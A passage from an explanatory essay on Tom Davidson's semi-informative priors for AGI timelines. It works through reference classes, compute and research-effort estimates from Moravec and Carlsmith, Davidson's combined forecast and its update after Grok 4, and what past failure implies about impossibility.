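Whether that is enough depends on how many failures are missing. The eleven examples took 860 years in total, or one success for every 78 years of work. Suppose that for each success, people gave up on two equally ambitious projects after a hundred years each. There would then be 11 successes in 3,060 years, or one in 278, which is close to Davidson's 1/300. With ten such failures for each success, the rate would be about one in 1,080. With two failures for each success, each abandoned after only thirty years, it would be one in 138. The factor of 3 is a guess, because Davidson lacked data on how often such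 fields succeed, though he writes that he would ideally have collected it.

He gives two reasons to think that AGI resembles the successes more than the failures. First, researchers would probably not have kept up a serious effort for decades if the goal were hopeless. Their persistence is weak evidence, since alchemists kept going for centuries. By this reasoning, each year without AGI also counts both as a failure and as a sign that the research is promising. Second, most experts consider AGI feasible, but experts at the time misjudged the feasibility of some of the achievements on his list.

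### Technologies in progress and past revolutions

Davidson also looked at transformative technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020, to check that his method does not predict an absurd number of breakthroughs. He assumed there were ten and that, on average, fewer than 0.5 of them would succeed within ten years, which gave him an upper limit of 1/100 for the first-trial probability. Expecting fewer than 0.25 successes lowers the limit to 1/300.

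A technology that started with a 1 in 100 chance of success each year and then failed for a hundred years would now have a chance of 1 in 200. The limit of 1/100 is therefore consistent with 0.5 successes among ten technologies in ten years, which is also a chance of 1 in 200 per technology each year.

The result depends on how many technologies are on the list. A reader of a forum post about Davidson's work, *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, argued that the same prior should apply to mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality, accurate forecasts more than ten years ahead, and medicine that extends lives faster than people age. If there were a hundred such goals, each with a 1 in 300 chance per year, one should succeed about every three years. Someone who finds that rate implausible has to lower the chance for some of the goals, though not necessarily for AGI. Davidson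 gives very little weight to the precise numbers from this class.

Another common objection to AGI is that its effects would be too large to be realistic. Davidson addressed this by estimating how often any technology transforms work and society as the Industrial Revolution did. AGI can't be more likely in a given year than such transformations as a whole, so their probability sets an upper limit on AGI's. He assumed that there have been two transformations in history and that the chance of one in each year is proportional to that year's technological progress. Recent years therefore count for much more, and the upper limit is 1 in 130 per year, compared with 1 in 5,000 if the chance were spread evenly over ten thousand years. With only two cases, one more or one fewer would change the result considerably, and Davidson notes that no past development may have had as large an impact as AGI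 would.

### Mathematical conjectures

Davidson's best data are about mathematics and come from AI Impacts, a project that researches the future of AI. Bergal explains in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* that the project's researchers collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia in 2014, recorded when people proposed and resolved them, and updated the list in 2020.

Some of the conjectures were still open, and leaving them out would have made the typical wait look too short. The researchers therefore used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which accounts for unfinished cases. For example, if mathematicians solve one of ten conjectures when it is 20 years old, 90% are still open at that age. If three of the other nine are only 30 years old today, they drop out of the count for later ages. If mathematicians then solve one of the remaining six at age 50, the estimated share still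 open at that age is 90% × 5/6, or 75%.

The results fit an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years, so half of the conjectures are still open after 117 years and a quarter after 234. An open conjecture therefore has the same chance of being resolved every year, about 1 in 170. On this curve, 66% of conjectures are still open after 70 years and 37% after 167 years, the time from 1859, when Riemann stated his hypothesis, to 2026.

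If the chance of resolving a conjecture is the same every year, the median time remaining is 117 years, whether the conjecture is new or has been open for seventy years. Davidson uses the conjectures only to choose a starting chance for human-level AI, then lowers it to account for the failures so far.

Bergal warns that the sample is biased because it contains only conjectures that people remember. People may be more likely to remember old conjectures that were solved, which would make waits look too short. They may also remember the hardest conjectures best, which would make waits look too long. The final hundred years of the data contain few points. The researchers left out the last point, at 750 years, because their spreadsheet could not fit a curve to a value of zero, though Bergal thinks the point agrees with the curve reasonably well.

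The rate may already be out of date for mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence* page reports that on 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced ten mathematical advances by Astra, a model it had not yet released. They included solutions to three problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Noga Alon of Princeton University, who has solved dozens of Erdős's problems, said that such models are "changing dramatically" how mathematicians work. A forecast for today's open conjectures should take these models into account, but they matter less for the first-trial probability, which describes what a person could reasonably have expected in 1956, when mathematicians had no such help.

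### How Davidson reaches 1/300

The table shows how likely seventy years without success would be in Davidson's model for the number or limit he drew from each class.

| Reference class | First-trial probability | Chance of seventy years without success | Davidson's view of the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies | 1/50 (optimistic) | 41% | Most informative |
| | 1/300 (conservative) | 81% | |
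| | above 1/3000 (lower limit) | below 98% | |
| Technologies in progress in 2020 | below 1/100 | above 59% | Weakly informative |
| Transformations of work and society | below 1/130 | above 65% | Somewhat informative |
| Mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | 71% | Least informative |

The figure for conjectures is higher than the 66% from AI Impacts' curve because Davidson's model allows for uncertainty about the annual chance.

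Seventy years without success would not be surprising for any of these classes, since even under the most optimistic estimate the probability of it is 41%. Anyone who says that AGI would have arrived by now if it were feasible is assuming that it should have been easier than most of the goals on Davidson's lists.

Davidson combines the classes by judgment rather than with a formula. He concludes that they support a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, prefers the higher end, and gives "~1/300, perhaps higher" as the best single number. He calls all the arguments "fairly weak", because for each class the data are poor, the relevance to AGI is unclear, or both. He thinks others could reasonably differ from his figures by a factor of 3 or more in either direction.

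These differences matter much more for the remaining wait than for the years already past. After seventy years of failure, a first-trial probability of 1/50 gives a 7.8% chance of AGI in the next ten years, and 1/3000 gives 0.3%. Epoch AI warns that the choice of reference classes greatly affects the conclusions.

### Flight, nuclear energy and fusion

Averages like these don't show how far off the goals seemed to people at the time. In 1799 the English landowner George Cayley designed an aircraft with fixed wings and a separate means of propulsion. A century later, nobody had made a controlled flight in a powered aircraft of that kind. In 1901, after disappointing tests with a glider, Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that people would not fly for fifty years. On 7 October 1903 an aircraft built by Samuel Langley, head of the Smithsonian Institution, fell into the Potomac River on launch.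 Two days later *The New York Times* suggested that a working flying machine might take between one million and ten million years to develop, but the Wrights flew one on 17 December.

Both forecasts relied on recent failures. But after Wilbur made his forecast, the brothers tested wing shapes in a wind tunnel, and in 1902 they built a glider they could steer. Someone who knew about that glider had good reason to expect powered flight soon, but could not have predicted this from the number of years since Cayley's design.

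Nuclear energy also came sooner than a leading expert expected. In 1903 Ernest Rutherford and Frederick Soddy showed that radioactive atoms release far more energy than any chemical reaction. Thirty years later nobody had found a practical way to use it, and Rutherford said in a speech that anyone who expected a source of power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech and soon thought of a chain reaction, in which neutrons released by one nucleus would break up others. At the end of 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that uranium nuclei can split. Even then, Enrico Fermi reportedly put the chance of a chain reaction at ten per cent. His team produced one in Chicago in December 1942, nine years after Rutherford's speech.

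Rutherford was right that the methods he knew used far more energy than they released, but he was wrong to treat them as the only possible methods. Davidson's model would not have done much better. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and failures counted from 1903, it would have given nuclear energy a 2.9% chance of arriving within ten years of the speech. Events that unlikely do sometimes happen, so this one case does not refute the model. But Rutherford's opinion is a problem for Davidson's choice of class. Nuclear power is on Davidson's list because it succeeded, though it might not have counted as "feasible" in 1933.

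These stories are a biased sample, because people repeat sceptics' remarks that turned out to be wrong and rarely quote the many people who correctly doubted that an invention would work.

Controlled fusion is a useful comparison because it is still unfinished. The aim is to generate power by joining light atomic nuclei, as the Sun does. Organised research began around 1951, and in 1952 the United States released fusion energy all at once in a hydrogen bomb. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha, president of a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that people would learn to control fusion within two decades. British scientists announced in January 1958 that their ZETA machine had probably achieved fusion, but withdrew the claim a few months later. In December 2022 an American laboratory produced 3.15 megajoules from a fusion reaction after its lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules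 to the fuel, the first time the reaction had released more energy than the fuel received. However, the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules of electricity. As of late 2026, no fusion plant supplies the public with power.

Fusion research is slightly older than AI research and has also not reached its central goal. Adding its 75 years of work to Davidson's eleven examples lowers their success rate only from one success per 78 years of research to one per 85, so leaving out a single case hardly changes the estimate. Fusion also gives us reason not to expect every long wait to end as suddenly as those for flight and nuclear energy did. People knew from the start that fusion was physically possible, and they have made measurable progress, but the remaining engineering has taken decades.

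### Which cases are comparable?

Davidson's reviewers suggested other reference classes, one of which was "crazy-hard ancient ambitions", including immortality, teleportation, mind control, soothsaying, turning lead into gold cheaply and flying to the Moon. Only flying to the Moon has been achieved. If people have wanted all six for about 2,000 years, that is one success in a combined 12,000 years. A first-trial probability of 1/12,000 would put the chance of AGI in the next ten years below 0.1%, compared with 2.6% for Davidson's 1/300.

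However, people wanted most of these things long before they could seriously try to get them. The Greek writer Lucian described a voyage to the Moon in the second century, about 1,800 years before anyone landed there, but the landing came twelve years after the first satellite. The estimated annual chance of success is therefore about 1 in 1,800 if we count from Lucian, or about 1 in 12 if we count from the satellite.

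Philosophers call this difficulty the reference class problem. A fifty-year-old man who smokes and runs marathons is in three classes with different death rates, and the statistics don't determine which rate to use for him. Alan Hájek, a philosopher who also reviewed Davidson's report, argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that every major account of probability faces a version of this problem, including those that treat probabilities as degrees of belief. Someone who says that 1/300 is only her opinion still needs a reason to base that opinion on one class rather than another.

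A common answer is to use the narrowest reference class that has reliable statistics. For the runner, this might be fifty-year-old smokers who exercise a lot. For AGI, the narrowest class contains only the attempt to build AGI, which has not succeeded yet, so it provides no base rate. Broader classes have more data but resemble AGI less. Davidson faced this trade-off with the conjectures, which had the best data but seemed least relevant. Averaging several classes, as he did informally, does not solve the problem, because someone still has to decide how much weight to give each one.

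With enough data, statisticians can make progress on the reference class problem. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) discusses models whose predictions must match the observed frequencies in many overlapping classes at once. Two models can pass this test and still disagree about individual cases. But the cases on which they disagree form another class, and the outcomes in that class can show that at least one of the models is wrong. An insurer with a million customers can run this check, but nobody can run it for the arrival of AGI, which will happen at most once.

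People who are unsure which reference class AGI belongs to can still let that doubt affect how much they learn from the failure to build it so far. Davidson credits Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, another reviewer, with linking reference classes to the number of virtual successes, which sets how firmly a person holds her first estimate. Failure should change that estimate little if AGI clearly belongs with goals that are all about equally hard, and more if it might belong to any of several very different groups.

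Suppose a forecaster in 1956 gave equal weight to first-trial probabilities of 1/50 and 1/3000, and so put the chance of AGI within ten years at 8.6%. Seventy years of failure were more likely under 1/3000, so by 2026 she gives that probability 70% of the weight, and her ten-year estimate has fallen to 2.5%. A second forecaster who used only 1/300 in 1956 would have moved from 3.2% to 2.6%. Their forecasts are now almost the same, but the failure to build AGI has changed the first forecaster's estimate much more because she was less sure which past goals AGI resembled.

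## Which years and efforts count as failed attempts

The calculations so far count each of the seventy years since 1956 as one failed attempt to build AGI. But a failed attempt is informative only if it could have succeeded. Someone who turns a car's key a hundred times with an empty tank learns nothing about whether the engine works. She would learn more from a single try with a full tank. If early AI researchers lacked something that any AGI needs, their failures should count as little evidence that AGI is impossible or far off.

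### Moravec and the missing computing power

Early AI efforts may have lacked computing power. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1978) wrote that AI researchers' machines were "a hundred thousand to a million times too slow" to match people at tasks such as seeing. He estimated that the human visual system can apply 10,000 simple operations, such as detecting edges, to a million-point image every second. The PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories, took at least 160 seconds to apply one, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. He then reduced this figure about tenfold because a computer need not apply every operation to every part of an image.

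He compared the problem to flight. With a weak engine, a designer has to find a nearly perfect wing, but with enough power even a shingle will fly. AI researchers were like the designer with the weak engine, looking for extremely efficient programs that might not exist.

Twenty years later, *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) extended the estimate to the whole brain. The retina detects about a million edges and movements ten times a second, and a vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain should take about 100 million MIPS.

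From 1960 to 1990, AI programs ran at about 1 MIPS, a hundred million times slower than that. Computers became a hundred thousand times more powerful over the same period, but AI laboratories used the improvement to buy cheaper machines rather than faster ones. In the 1950s they had the largest computers available. By the mid-1980s individual researchers had their own workstations, which cost about $10,000 and were roughly as fast as the laboratories' million-dollar machines of the 1970s. The power available to a single program began to double every year only after 1990, and it reached 500 MIPS by 1998.

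Many experienced AI researchers scoffed at the idea of human-level machines within a few decades, because fifty years of work had produced machines that barely matched an insect. Moravec replied that the field had "marked time" for thirty of those years.

Moravec's own forecasts give some reason for caution. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004), he recalled that in 1974 he thought a trillion operations per second would be enough, and that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could get there in about ten years. By the mid-1980s his estimate was ten trillion, and he expected an affordable machine of that power by 2020 or 2030. In the 1990s he raised the estimate to a hundred trillion (100 million MIPS). A sceptic could say that he raised it whenever he needed to explain why AI had not arrived. But even the 1974 figure is a million times what AI programs had at the time,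 so the revisions give more reason to doubt his dates than to doubt that the computers of 1970 were too slow.

### Carlsmith's estimate for the brain

Joseph Carlsmith, a colleague of Davidson's at Open Philanthropy, made a more thorough estimate in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). He measured computing power in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as adding or multiplying two numbers. He consulted more than thirty experts and compared several methods, relying most on estimates of the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms closely enough to reproduce what it can do. He gave less weight to Moravec's method of scaling up from the retina, partly because the retina may differ from the rest of the brain. He also used the brain's energy supply and the physical limits of computation to set an upper bound.

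Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough. He found anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible, and gave less than a 10% chance that the task needs more than 10²¹. Moravec's figure, about 10¹⁴ instructions per second, falls within that plausible range. Carlsmith warned that neuroscientists have not reached a consensus on the question.

These estimates give the computing power that would be enough with the right software, which may be very hard to write. They don't give the minimum, because a program might do the brain's job more efficiently than the brain does, so they can't prove that AGI was out of reach in 1970. But a 1-MIPS computer was about ten million times slower than even the bottom of Carlsmith's range, so AGI on such a computer would have needed a program more efficient than the brain by roughly that factor.

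Training an AI system can also take far more computation than running it. Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition system that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, a billion times as much. In 2020 a processor that cost about $10,000 could do 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, which is enough to run the equivalent of a brain by Moravec's estimate, but that does not mean that anyone could afford to train it.

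### AI winters

Money was also short for much of the seventy years. People in the field call the periods when funders lost interest "AI winters" and usually date them to the middle and late 1970s and the years around 1990. Moravec writes that American military support fell sharply in the 1970s as the Vietnam War ended, and that the main research centres survived on small grants and ageing equipment. Since the centres survived, these years count as attempts of a kind, though weaker ones than the years before.

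Leaving out the lean years makes little difference in Davidson's model. If fifteen of the seventy years were too lean to count, the chance of AGI in the next ten years rises from 2.6% to 2.7% with a first-trial probability of 1/300, and from 5.6% to 6.1% with 1/100. Leaving out all thirty years of the 1-MIPS computers that Moravec describes raises the chance only to 2.9% and 6.7%, respectively.

Computing power also remained scarce after funding improved in the early 1980s. More groups were sharing the money, and each program still ran at about 1 MIPS. Someone who accepts Moravec's argument should therefore discount the well-funded years before 1990 as well as the poorly funded ones.

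### Counting from 2000

The start date in Davidson's model is when failures begin to count as informative. His main alternative to 1956 is 2000, because around then a billion dollars would first have bought 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. The table applies his formula to both dates.

| First-trial probability | Chance of AGI in the next ten years, counting from 1956 | Counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 7.8% | 12% |
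| 1/100 | 5.6% | 7.4% |
| 1/300 | 2.6% | 3.0% |
| 1/1000 | 0.9% | 1.0% |

The later date matters mainly to people who thought AGI would be fairly easy, since the early failures had lowered their estimates the most.

But the table uses the same first-trial probability in both columns, and moving the start date is a reason to reconsider that number too, because it is now the probability of success in the first year with adequate hardware. If hardware was the main obstacle, success was more likely in that year than in 1956. Davidson's highest forecasts combine a high first-trial probability with a late start date.

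One could also argue for starting the count much earlier, since people have tried to automate their work since ancient times. If every year from 5000 BC counts as a full attempt, the chance of AGI by 2036 falls to about 0.2%. Davidson considers this misleading, because technology advanced so slowly in the ancient world. When he weights each year by its technological progress, the seven thousand years before 1956 count as only 139 modern years. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, including them lowers his 2021 estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 3.1%.

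### Counting research instead of years

Davidson also defines a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years ever spent on AI, to account for the growing number of people who work on it.

He uses percentages because of a standard economic model of research, in which technology advances at the rate

d*A*/d*t* = δ*LA*^φ

Here *A* is the level of AI technology, *L* is the number of researchers, δ is a constant, and φ describes how much earlier progress helps or hinders later work. If φ is less than 1, as Davidson assumes, adding up progress over time makes *A* proportional to *R*^(1/(1−φ)), where *R* is total researcher-years so far. If φ is 1/2, for example, *A* is proportional to *R*², so 1% more research raises the level of technology by about 2%, whether the field has done a thousand researcher-years or a million. Davidson then assumes that each 1% rise in technology has the same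 unknown chance of producing AGI, which implies that the chance is also the same for each 1% rise in total research.

To compare these trials with years, he uses the rate at which research normally grows. The effective number of researchers in the United States grew by 4.3% a year from 1930 to 2014. For AI he uses 11% a year, based on the growth in published papers. At 4.3% growth a field completes about 4.2 of the 1% steps each year, and at 11% it completes about 10.5. A year of AI research therefore counts as about two and a half ordinary years.

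On this basis, the 64 years from 1956 to 2020 count as about 159 failed years, and the 16 years from 2020 to 2036 count as about 40 further attempts. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is

40/(299 + 159 + 40) = 8%

compared with 16/(299 + 64 + 16), or about 4%, for calendar years. Faster growth adds both failures in the past and attempts in the future. The future attempts have more effect because the 159 failures are added to 299 virtual ones that were there from the start.

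The answer depends on the growth rate, and the estimates for AI in Davidson's sources range from 3% to 21% a year. The chance of human-level AI by 2036 would be 3.2% at the lowest rate and 11% at the highest.

### Counting computation

Davidson's other unit is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation anyone has used to develop an AI system. A tenfold increase contains about 231 such steps, because 1.01 to the power of 231 is about 10.

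When an input grows quickly, a few years can contain more of these trials than several earlier decades. If the speed of AI researchers' computers is a fair guide to how much computation they used, there were almost no trials from 1960 to 1990, when the speed barely changed, and more than 600 from 1990 to 1998, when it rose from 1 to 500 MIPS. Growth continued after that, and Davidson reports that spending on the largest training runs rose more than tenfold every two years from 2012 to 2018.

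He counted nearly eighteen tenfold increases from the computation that one dollar would have bought in 1956 to the 3 × 10²³ FLOP that OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020, at a cost of about $4.6 million. For the future, he assumed that computation would become a hundred times cheaper by 2036, and that the most expensive training run by then would cost either $100 million or $100 billion. This adds 3.3 or 6.3 more tenfold increases.

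He still needed a chance of success for each step, and took it from four different models.

One of them compares computation with research. OpenAI found that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a standard image-recognition test by a factor of 44 in seven years, or about five and a half halvings. The total amount of AI research roughly doubled in that time. Davidson therefore treated one doubling of research as worth about five doublings of computation.

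The other models use estimates from biology, as his colleague Ajeya Cotra did in a draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. TAI is transformative AI, meaning AI with an enormous effect on society. According to Epoch AI, Cotra assumed that the main obstacle is the computation needed for training, and used the human brain to estimate how much a transformative system would need. She then asked when developers could afford that much.

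Davidson's "lifetime anchor" multiplies Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP per second by the billion seconds in thirty years of life, which gives 10²⁴ FLOP. He supposed that AGI had a 50% chance of arriving by the time someone used that much computation on one system. The "evolutionary anchor" replaces a lifetime with the whole of evolution. Cotra estimated that the nervous systems of all the animals in our evolutionary past performed about 10⁴¹ FLOP. Under this anchor, no attempt counts until a system uses 10²¹ FLOP, on the grounds that developers would have to run an AGI for at least two weeks to find its faults, and running a brain for that long would take about this much computation. The last model, log-uniform, also covers the range from 10²¹ to 10⁴¹ FLOP but spreads the probability evenly over the tenfold steps between them.

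| Model | AGI by 2036 if the largest run costs $100 million | If it costs $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with research | 7% | 13% |
| Lifetime anchor | 9% | 16% |
| Evolutionary anchor | 13% | 22% |
| Log-uniform | 15% | 29% |
| Average | 11% | 20% |

Davidson gave equal weight to the two levels of spending and arrived at 15%. It would be wrong to raise this figure further on the grounds that early computers were too slow, because two of the four models, which carry half the weight, already ignore everything before 10²¹ FLOP. These two models also give the highest results.

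He admits that he does not literally believe any of the biological hypotheses. They also depart from his plan to use only what a person isolated since 1956 would know.

### The combined forecast

Davidson combined the three units with the weights in the table, which he says he set by intuition.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability per calendar year | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
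| Start date | 1956 | 85% on 1956, 15% on 2000 | 20% on 1956, 80% on 2000 |
| Weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Weight on researcher-years | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on computation | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| Chance of AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

As a rough check on the central result, 30% each of 4%, 8% and 15%, plus nothing for the case where AGI is impossible, adds up to 8.1%. Davidson's full calculation also reduces the weight on any rule under which failure up to 2020 was unlikely.

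Much of the difference between 1% and 18% comes from choices about what counts as an attempt. The low estimate ignores computation and counts every year since 1956, while the high estimate gives most of its weight to fast-growing inputs and to failures since 2000.

The central forecast also depends heavily on the assumed growth in research effort. Epoch AI reports that the forecast gives about an 11% chance of AGI by 2050, only three percentage points more than by 2036. Davidson assumed that growth in the number of researchers would fall to 4% a year after 2036 and that spending on computation would level off, so the later years contain fewer attempts.

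### The log-uniform model and Grok 4

In the log-uniform model, Davidson assigns a 20% probability to AGI needing more than 10⁴¹ FLOP. The remaining 80% is divided evenly among the twenty tenfold steps between 10²¹ and 10⁴¹ FLOP, so each step gets 4%.

Epoch AI estimates that Elon Musk's company xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, which it released in July 2025. This is 5.7 steps above 10²¹. If AGI is still absent at that level, the model rules out 5.7 × 4%, or about 23% of the original probability, and 77% remains. The chance that the next tenfold increase will produce AGI is then

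4%/77% = 5.2%

The chance of reaching AGI at the next step was 4% at the start and 4.4% after GPT-3. As with the deadline of 2056, each failure raises the chance for the next step. Here the failures also raise the probability that AGI needs more than 10⁴¹ FLOP, the top of the range, from 20% to 26%.

In Davidson's other three models, the same record lowers the chance of success at the next tenfold step in computation instead of raising it. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, that chance falls from 4.3% to 3.7% under the evolutionary anchor, from 2.7% to 2.5% under the lifetime anchor, and from 2.2% to 2.0% in the comparison with research. Whether failure at one scale raises or lowers the chance of success at the next therefore depends on whether one believes in an upper limit on the computation needed, such as 10⁴¹. The amount of computation evolution used is only a weak reason to believe in such a limit,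 since developers may be unable to copy what evolution did even with the same resources.

### What has happened since 2021

Davidson's lower spending assumption, combined with his price assumption, implies a largest training run of about 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by 2036. He called this case conservative and allowed sixteen years for the increase, but Grok 4 came close to that figure in 2025, after about five.

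On his assumptions, Grok 4's computation would have cost about $77 million if the whole hundredfold fall in prices had already happened by 2025, and about $1.8 billion if prices were falling steadily towards that level. Spending had therefore probably passed his lower figure of $100 million about a decade early.

His lower case gave an average chance of 11% that AGI would arrive by 2036, but developers have now made nearly all the attempts on which that chance rested without reaching AGI. His higher case, about 6.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, is still three tenfold increases in compute away. If developers get there by 2036, the four models give an average chance of about 10% that AGI will arrive by then, given that it had not arrived by Grok 4, down from 20% for the same case in 2021.

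Rapid growth in computation therefore makes attempts happen sooner, and if they fail, fewer are left for later. The forecast for 2036 now depends on whether computation can keep growing at anything like the recent rate. It grew about 1,700-fold from GPT-3 to Grok 4, and another five years at that pace would take it past Davidson's higher case.

### Is failure now stronger evidence than failure in 1970?

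Under the log-uniform model, AGI could not have existed in 1970, so its absence then was no evidence that it is impossible or far off. Under the same model, AGI had a 14% chance of arriving in the five years between GPT-3 and Grok 4. Its absence after those years is some evidence that AGI is harder than the model's lower steps suggest, but the evidence is weak because that outcome had an 86% chance. AGI's absence is stronger evidence against the lifetime anchor. Grok 4 used 500 times as much computation as a human brain performs in thirty years, and under that anchor AGI had a slightly better than even chance of existing by then.

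But these models rule out a level of computation too soon, as soon as one system has used it. Developers need time to learn what they can do with a new amount of computing power, and a single training run tests only one way of using it. Moravec similarly argued that engineers refined aircraft wings most effectively after they had flown some bad ones. The failure of the largest systems so far is stronger evidence than the failure of a PDP-10, but it will become stronger still if researchers work with machines of this size for ten years without building AGI.

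### The reply that ideas are missing

All of this assumes that computing power was the obstacle. John McCarthy, who helped organise the Dartmouth workshop and later supervised Moravec, disagreed. Moravec recalls that McCarthy thought existing computers were sufficient and that AI needed theoretical breakthroughs, which he jokingly put at "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". In *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) still held that the computers of thirty years earlier were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them".

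If McCarthy was right, a better idea could have succeeded on the machines of the 1970s, so the failures of that decade count in full. He also thought that when a program needs vast computation to match a person, its designers have not understood how to do the task efficiently. He complained that chess research had become like genetics in which scientists breed fruit flies to win races. On this view, a huge training run would be a poor test of whether AGI is near.

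The board game Go is a test of this view. In 2007 Go programs were very weak, and McCarthy blamed a failure to understand how people divide a position into parts and analyse each one. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its designers had not programmed it to divide a position as people do. It learned from games, and a later version, AlphaGo Zero, trained on about five million games against itself. This favours Moravec, since no computer of the 1970s could have done that much training. But people also had to develop the idea of training a program this way, so McCarthy was partly right.

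The two explanations are also hard to separate because computing power helps people find ideas. Moravec expected faster machines to let researchers compare rival methods by experiment instead of arguing about them. Carlsmith points out that training turns computation and data into software that nobody would otherwise know how to write. This weakens McCarthy's assumption that programmers must understand an ability before a machine can have it, though it does not show that training can supply every missing idea.

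Someone who is still sure that ideas are the obstacle can drop computation from Davidson's central case and split its weight equally between years and research. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then about 45% × 4% + 45% × 8%, or 5.4%, instead of 8%. The forecast falls by only about a third because the number of people looking for ideas has also been growing quickly. McCarthy reported that most AI researchers thought new fundamental ideas were necessary, and that nobody could therefore predict when human-level intelligence would arrive, but he did not conclude that it was far off.

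## Whether past failure suggests impossibility

A lack of computing power or ideas would explain why nobody has built AGI so far. Another explanation is that building it is impossible.

### The calculation

The likelihood ratio in favour of impossibility is 1 divided by the chance of no success by now if AGI is possible. In Davidson's model, with a first-trial probability of 1/*N* and *n* failed years, that chance is

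(*N* − 1)/(*N* − 1 + *n*)

With *N* = 300 and *n* = 70, the probability of no success so far, if human-level AI is possible, is 299/369, or 81%, so the likelihood ratio in favor of impossibility is 1.23. Suppose that in 1956 a person gave impossibility a prior of 10%, the weight Davidson uses in his central case. Multiplying her prior odds of 1 to 9 by 1.23 gives 1.23 to 9, a posterior of 12%.

The table repeats the calculation for other first-trial probabilities and other priors.

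| First-trial probability if AGI is possible | Chance of seventy years without AGI | Likelihood ratio for "impossible" | Posterior from a 1% prior | From 10% | From 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 93% | 1.07 | 1.1% | 11% | 52% |
| 1/300 | 81% | 1.23 | 1.2% | 12% | 55% |
| 1/100 | 59% | 1.7 | 1.7% | 16% | 63% |
| 1/50 | 41% | 2.4 | 2.4% | 21% | 71% |
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1.4% | 71 | 42% | 89% | 99% |

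Except in the last row, the posterior stays fairly close to the prior. Someone who began with a 10% probability that AGI is impossible should now lean strongly towards impossibility only if she had expected early success. Under Laplace's rule, she thought in 1956 that AGI had an even chance of arriving within a year, so its absence in the decades since has greatly surprised her.

Even she could explain the surprise another way: AGI is possible but much harder than she thought. Suppose she had given 10% to impossibility, 10% to AGI being so hard that it was certain to take more than seventy years, and 80% to Laplace's rule. She would now give 47% to "impossible", 47% to "very hard" and 5% to Laplace's rule. The failures have almost eliminated the hypothesis that AGI is easy, but they can't distinguish between the other two, because both predicted those failures with certainty.

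Measuring past failure by research effort instead of years changes the result little. On Davidson's figures, the growing number of researchers makes the period from 1956 to 2026 equivalent to about 174 ordinary years of failure. With *N* = 300, that raises a 10% prior that human-level AI is impossible to 15%. To raise it from 10% to 50%, the chance of seeing no success so far if human-level AI is possible would have to fall to one in nine, which takes 8 × (*N* − 1) failed years. That is 8 years under Laplace's rule, but 2,392 years for someone who started with a 1/300 chance of success per year. Counting ordinary years from 1956, she would reach even odds in 4348.

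Allowing for impossibility also lowers the forecast for the next ten years, though only slightly for most people. With *N* = 300 and a 10% prior on impossibility, the chance of AGI within ten years falls from 2.6% to 2.3%. For the believer in Laplace's rule, it falls from 12% to 1.4%. Her forecast is now the lower of the two because she now thinks that AGI is probably impossible.

A person's estimate of the chance that human-level AI is impossible therefore depends mainly on her prior, the estimate she held before counting any failures. Whether that prior is 1% or 50%, she needs reasons for it that don't come from the record of past failures.

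### Goals that proved impossible

For some 2,300 years people tried to square the circle, which means constructing a square with the same area as a given circle, using only a compass and an unmarked straightedge. In 1775 the Paris Academy of Sciences announced that it would examine no more proposed solutions. This sensibly saved its members' time, but nobody had yet proved the task impossible. If we apply Davidson's formula to the circle, with *N* = 300 and a 10% prior probability of impossibility, even 2,300 years of failure raise that probability only to 49%.

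In 1882, Ferdinand von Lindemann proved, without relying on anyone's failed attempts, that a compass and straightedge cannot construct a square with the same area as a given circle. Starting from a length of 1, these tools can produce only lengths calculable by addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and taking square roots. Every such length solves some polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, as √2 solves *x*² − 2 = 0. A circle of radius 1 has an area of π, so the square would need sides of length √π. Lindemann proved that π solves no equation of this kind, so √π does not either.

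Lindemann's proof that the circle cannot be squared with compass and straightedge covers every possible attempt because the rules specify the permitted tools exactly. It does not cover other tools, and Greek mathematicians had already squared the circle using the quadratrix, a curve that nobody can draw with compass and straightedge alone.

Inventors of perpetual motion machines also failed for centuries, and the Academy turned away their designs in the same announcement. These failures did contribute something to the eventual theory, because the physicist Hermann von Helmholtz started from the impossibility of perpetual motion when he set out the conservation of energy in 1847. But physicists now trust that law because very precise tests have supported it for heat, electricity, chemistry and moving bodies. They can reject a new design without building it, because it would have to break the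 law to work.

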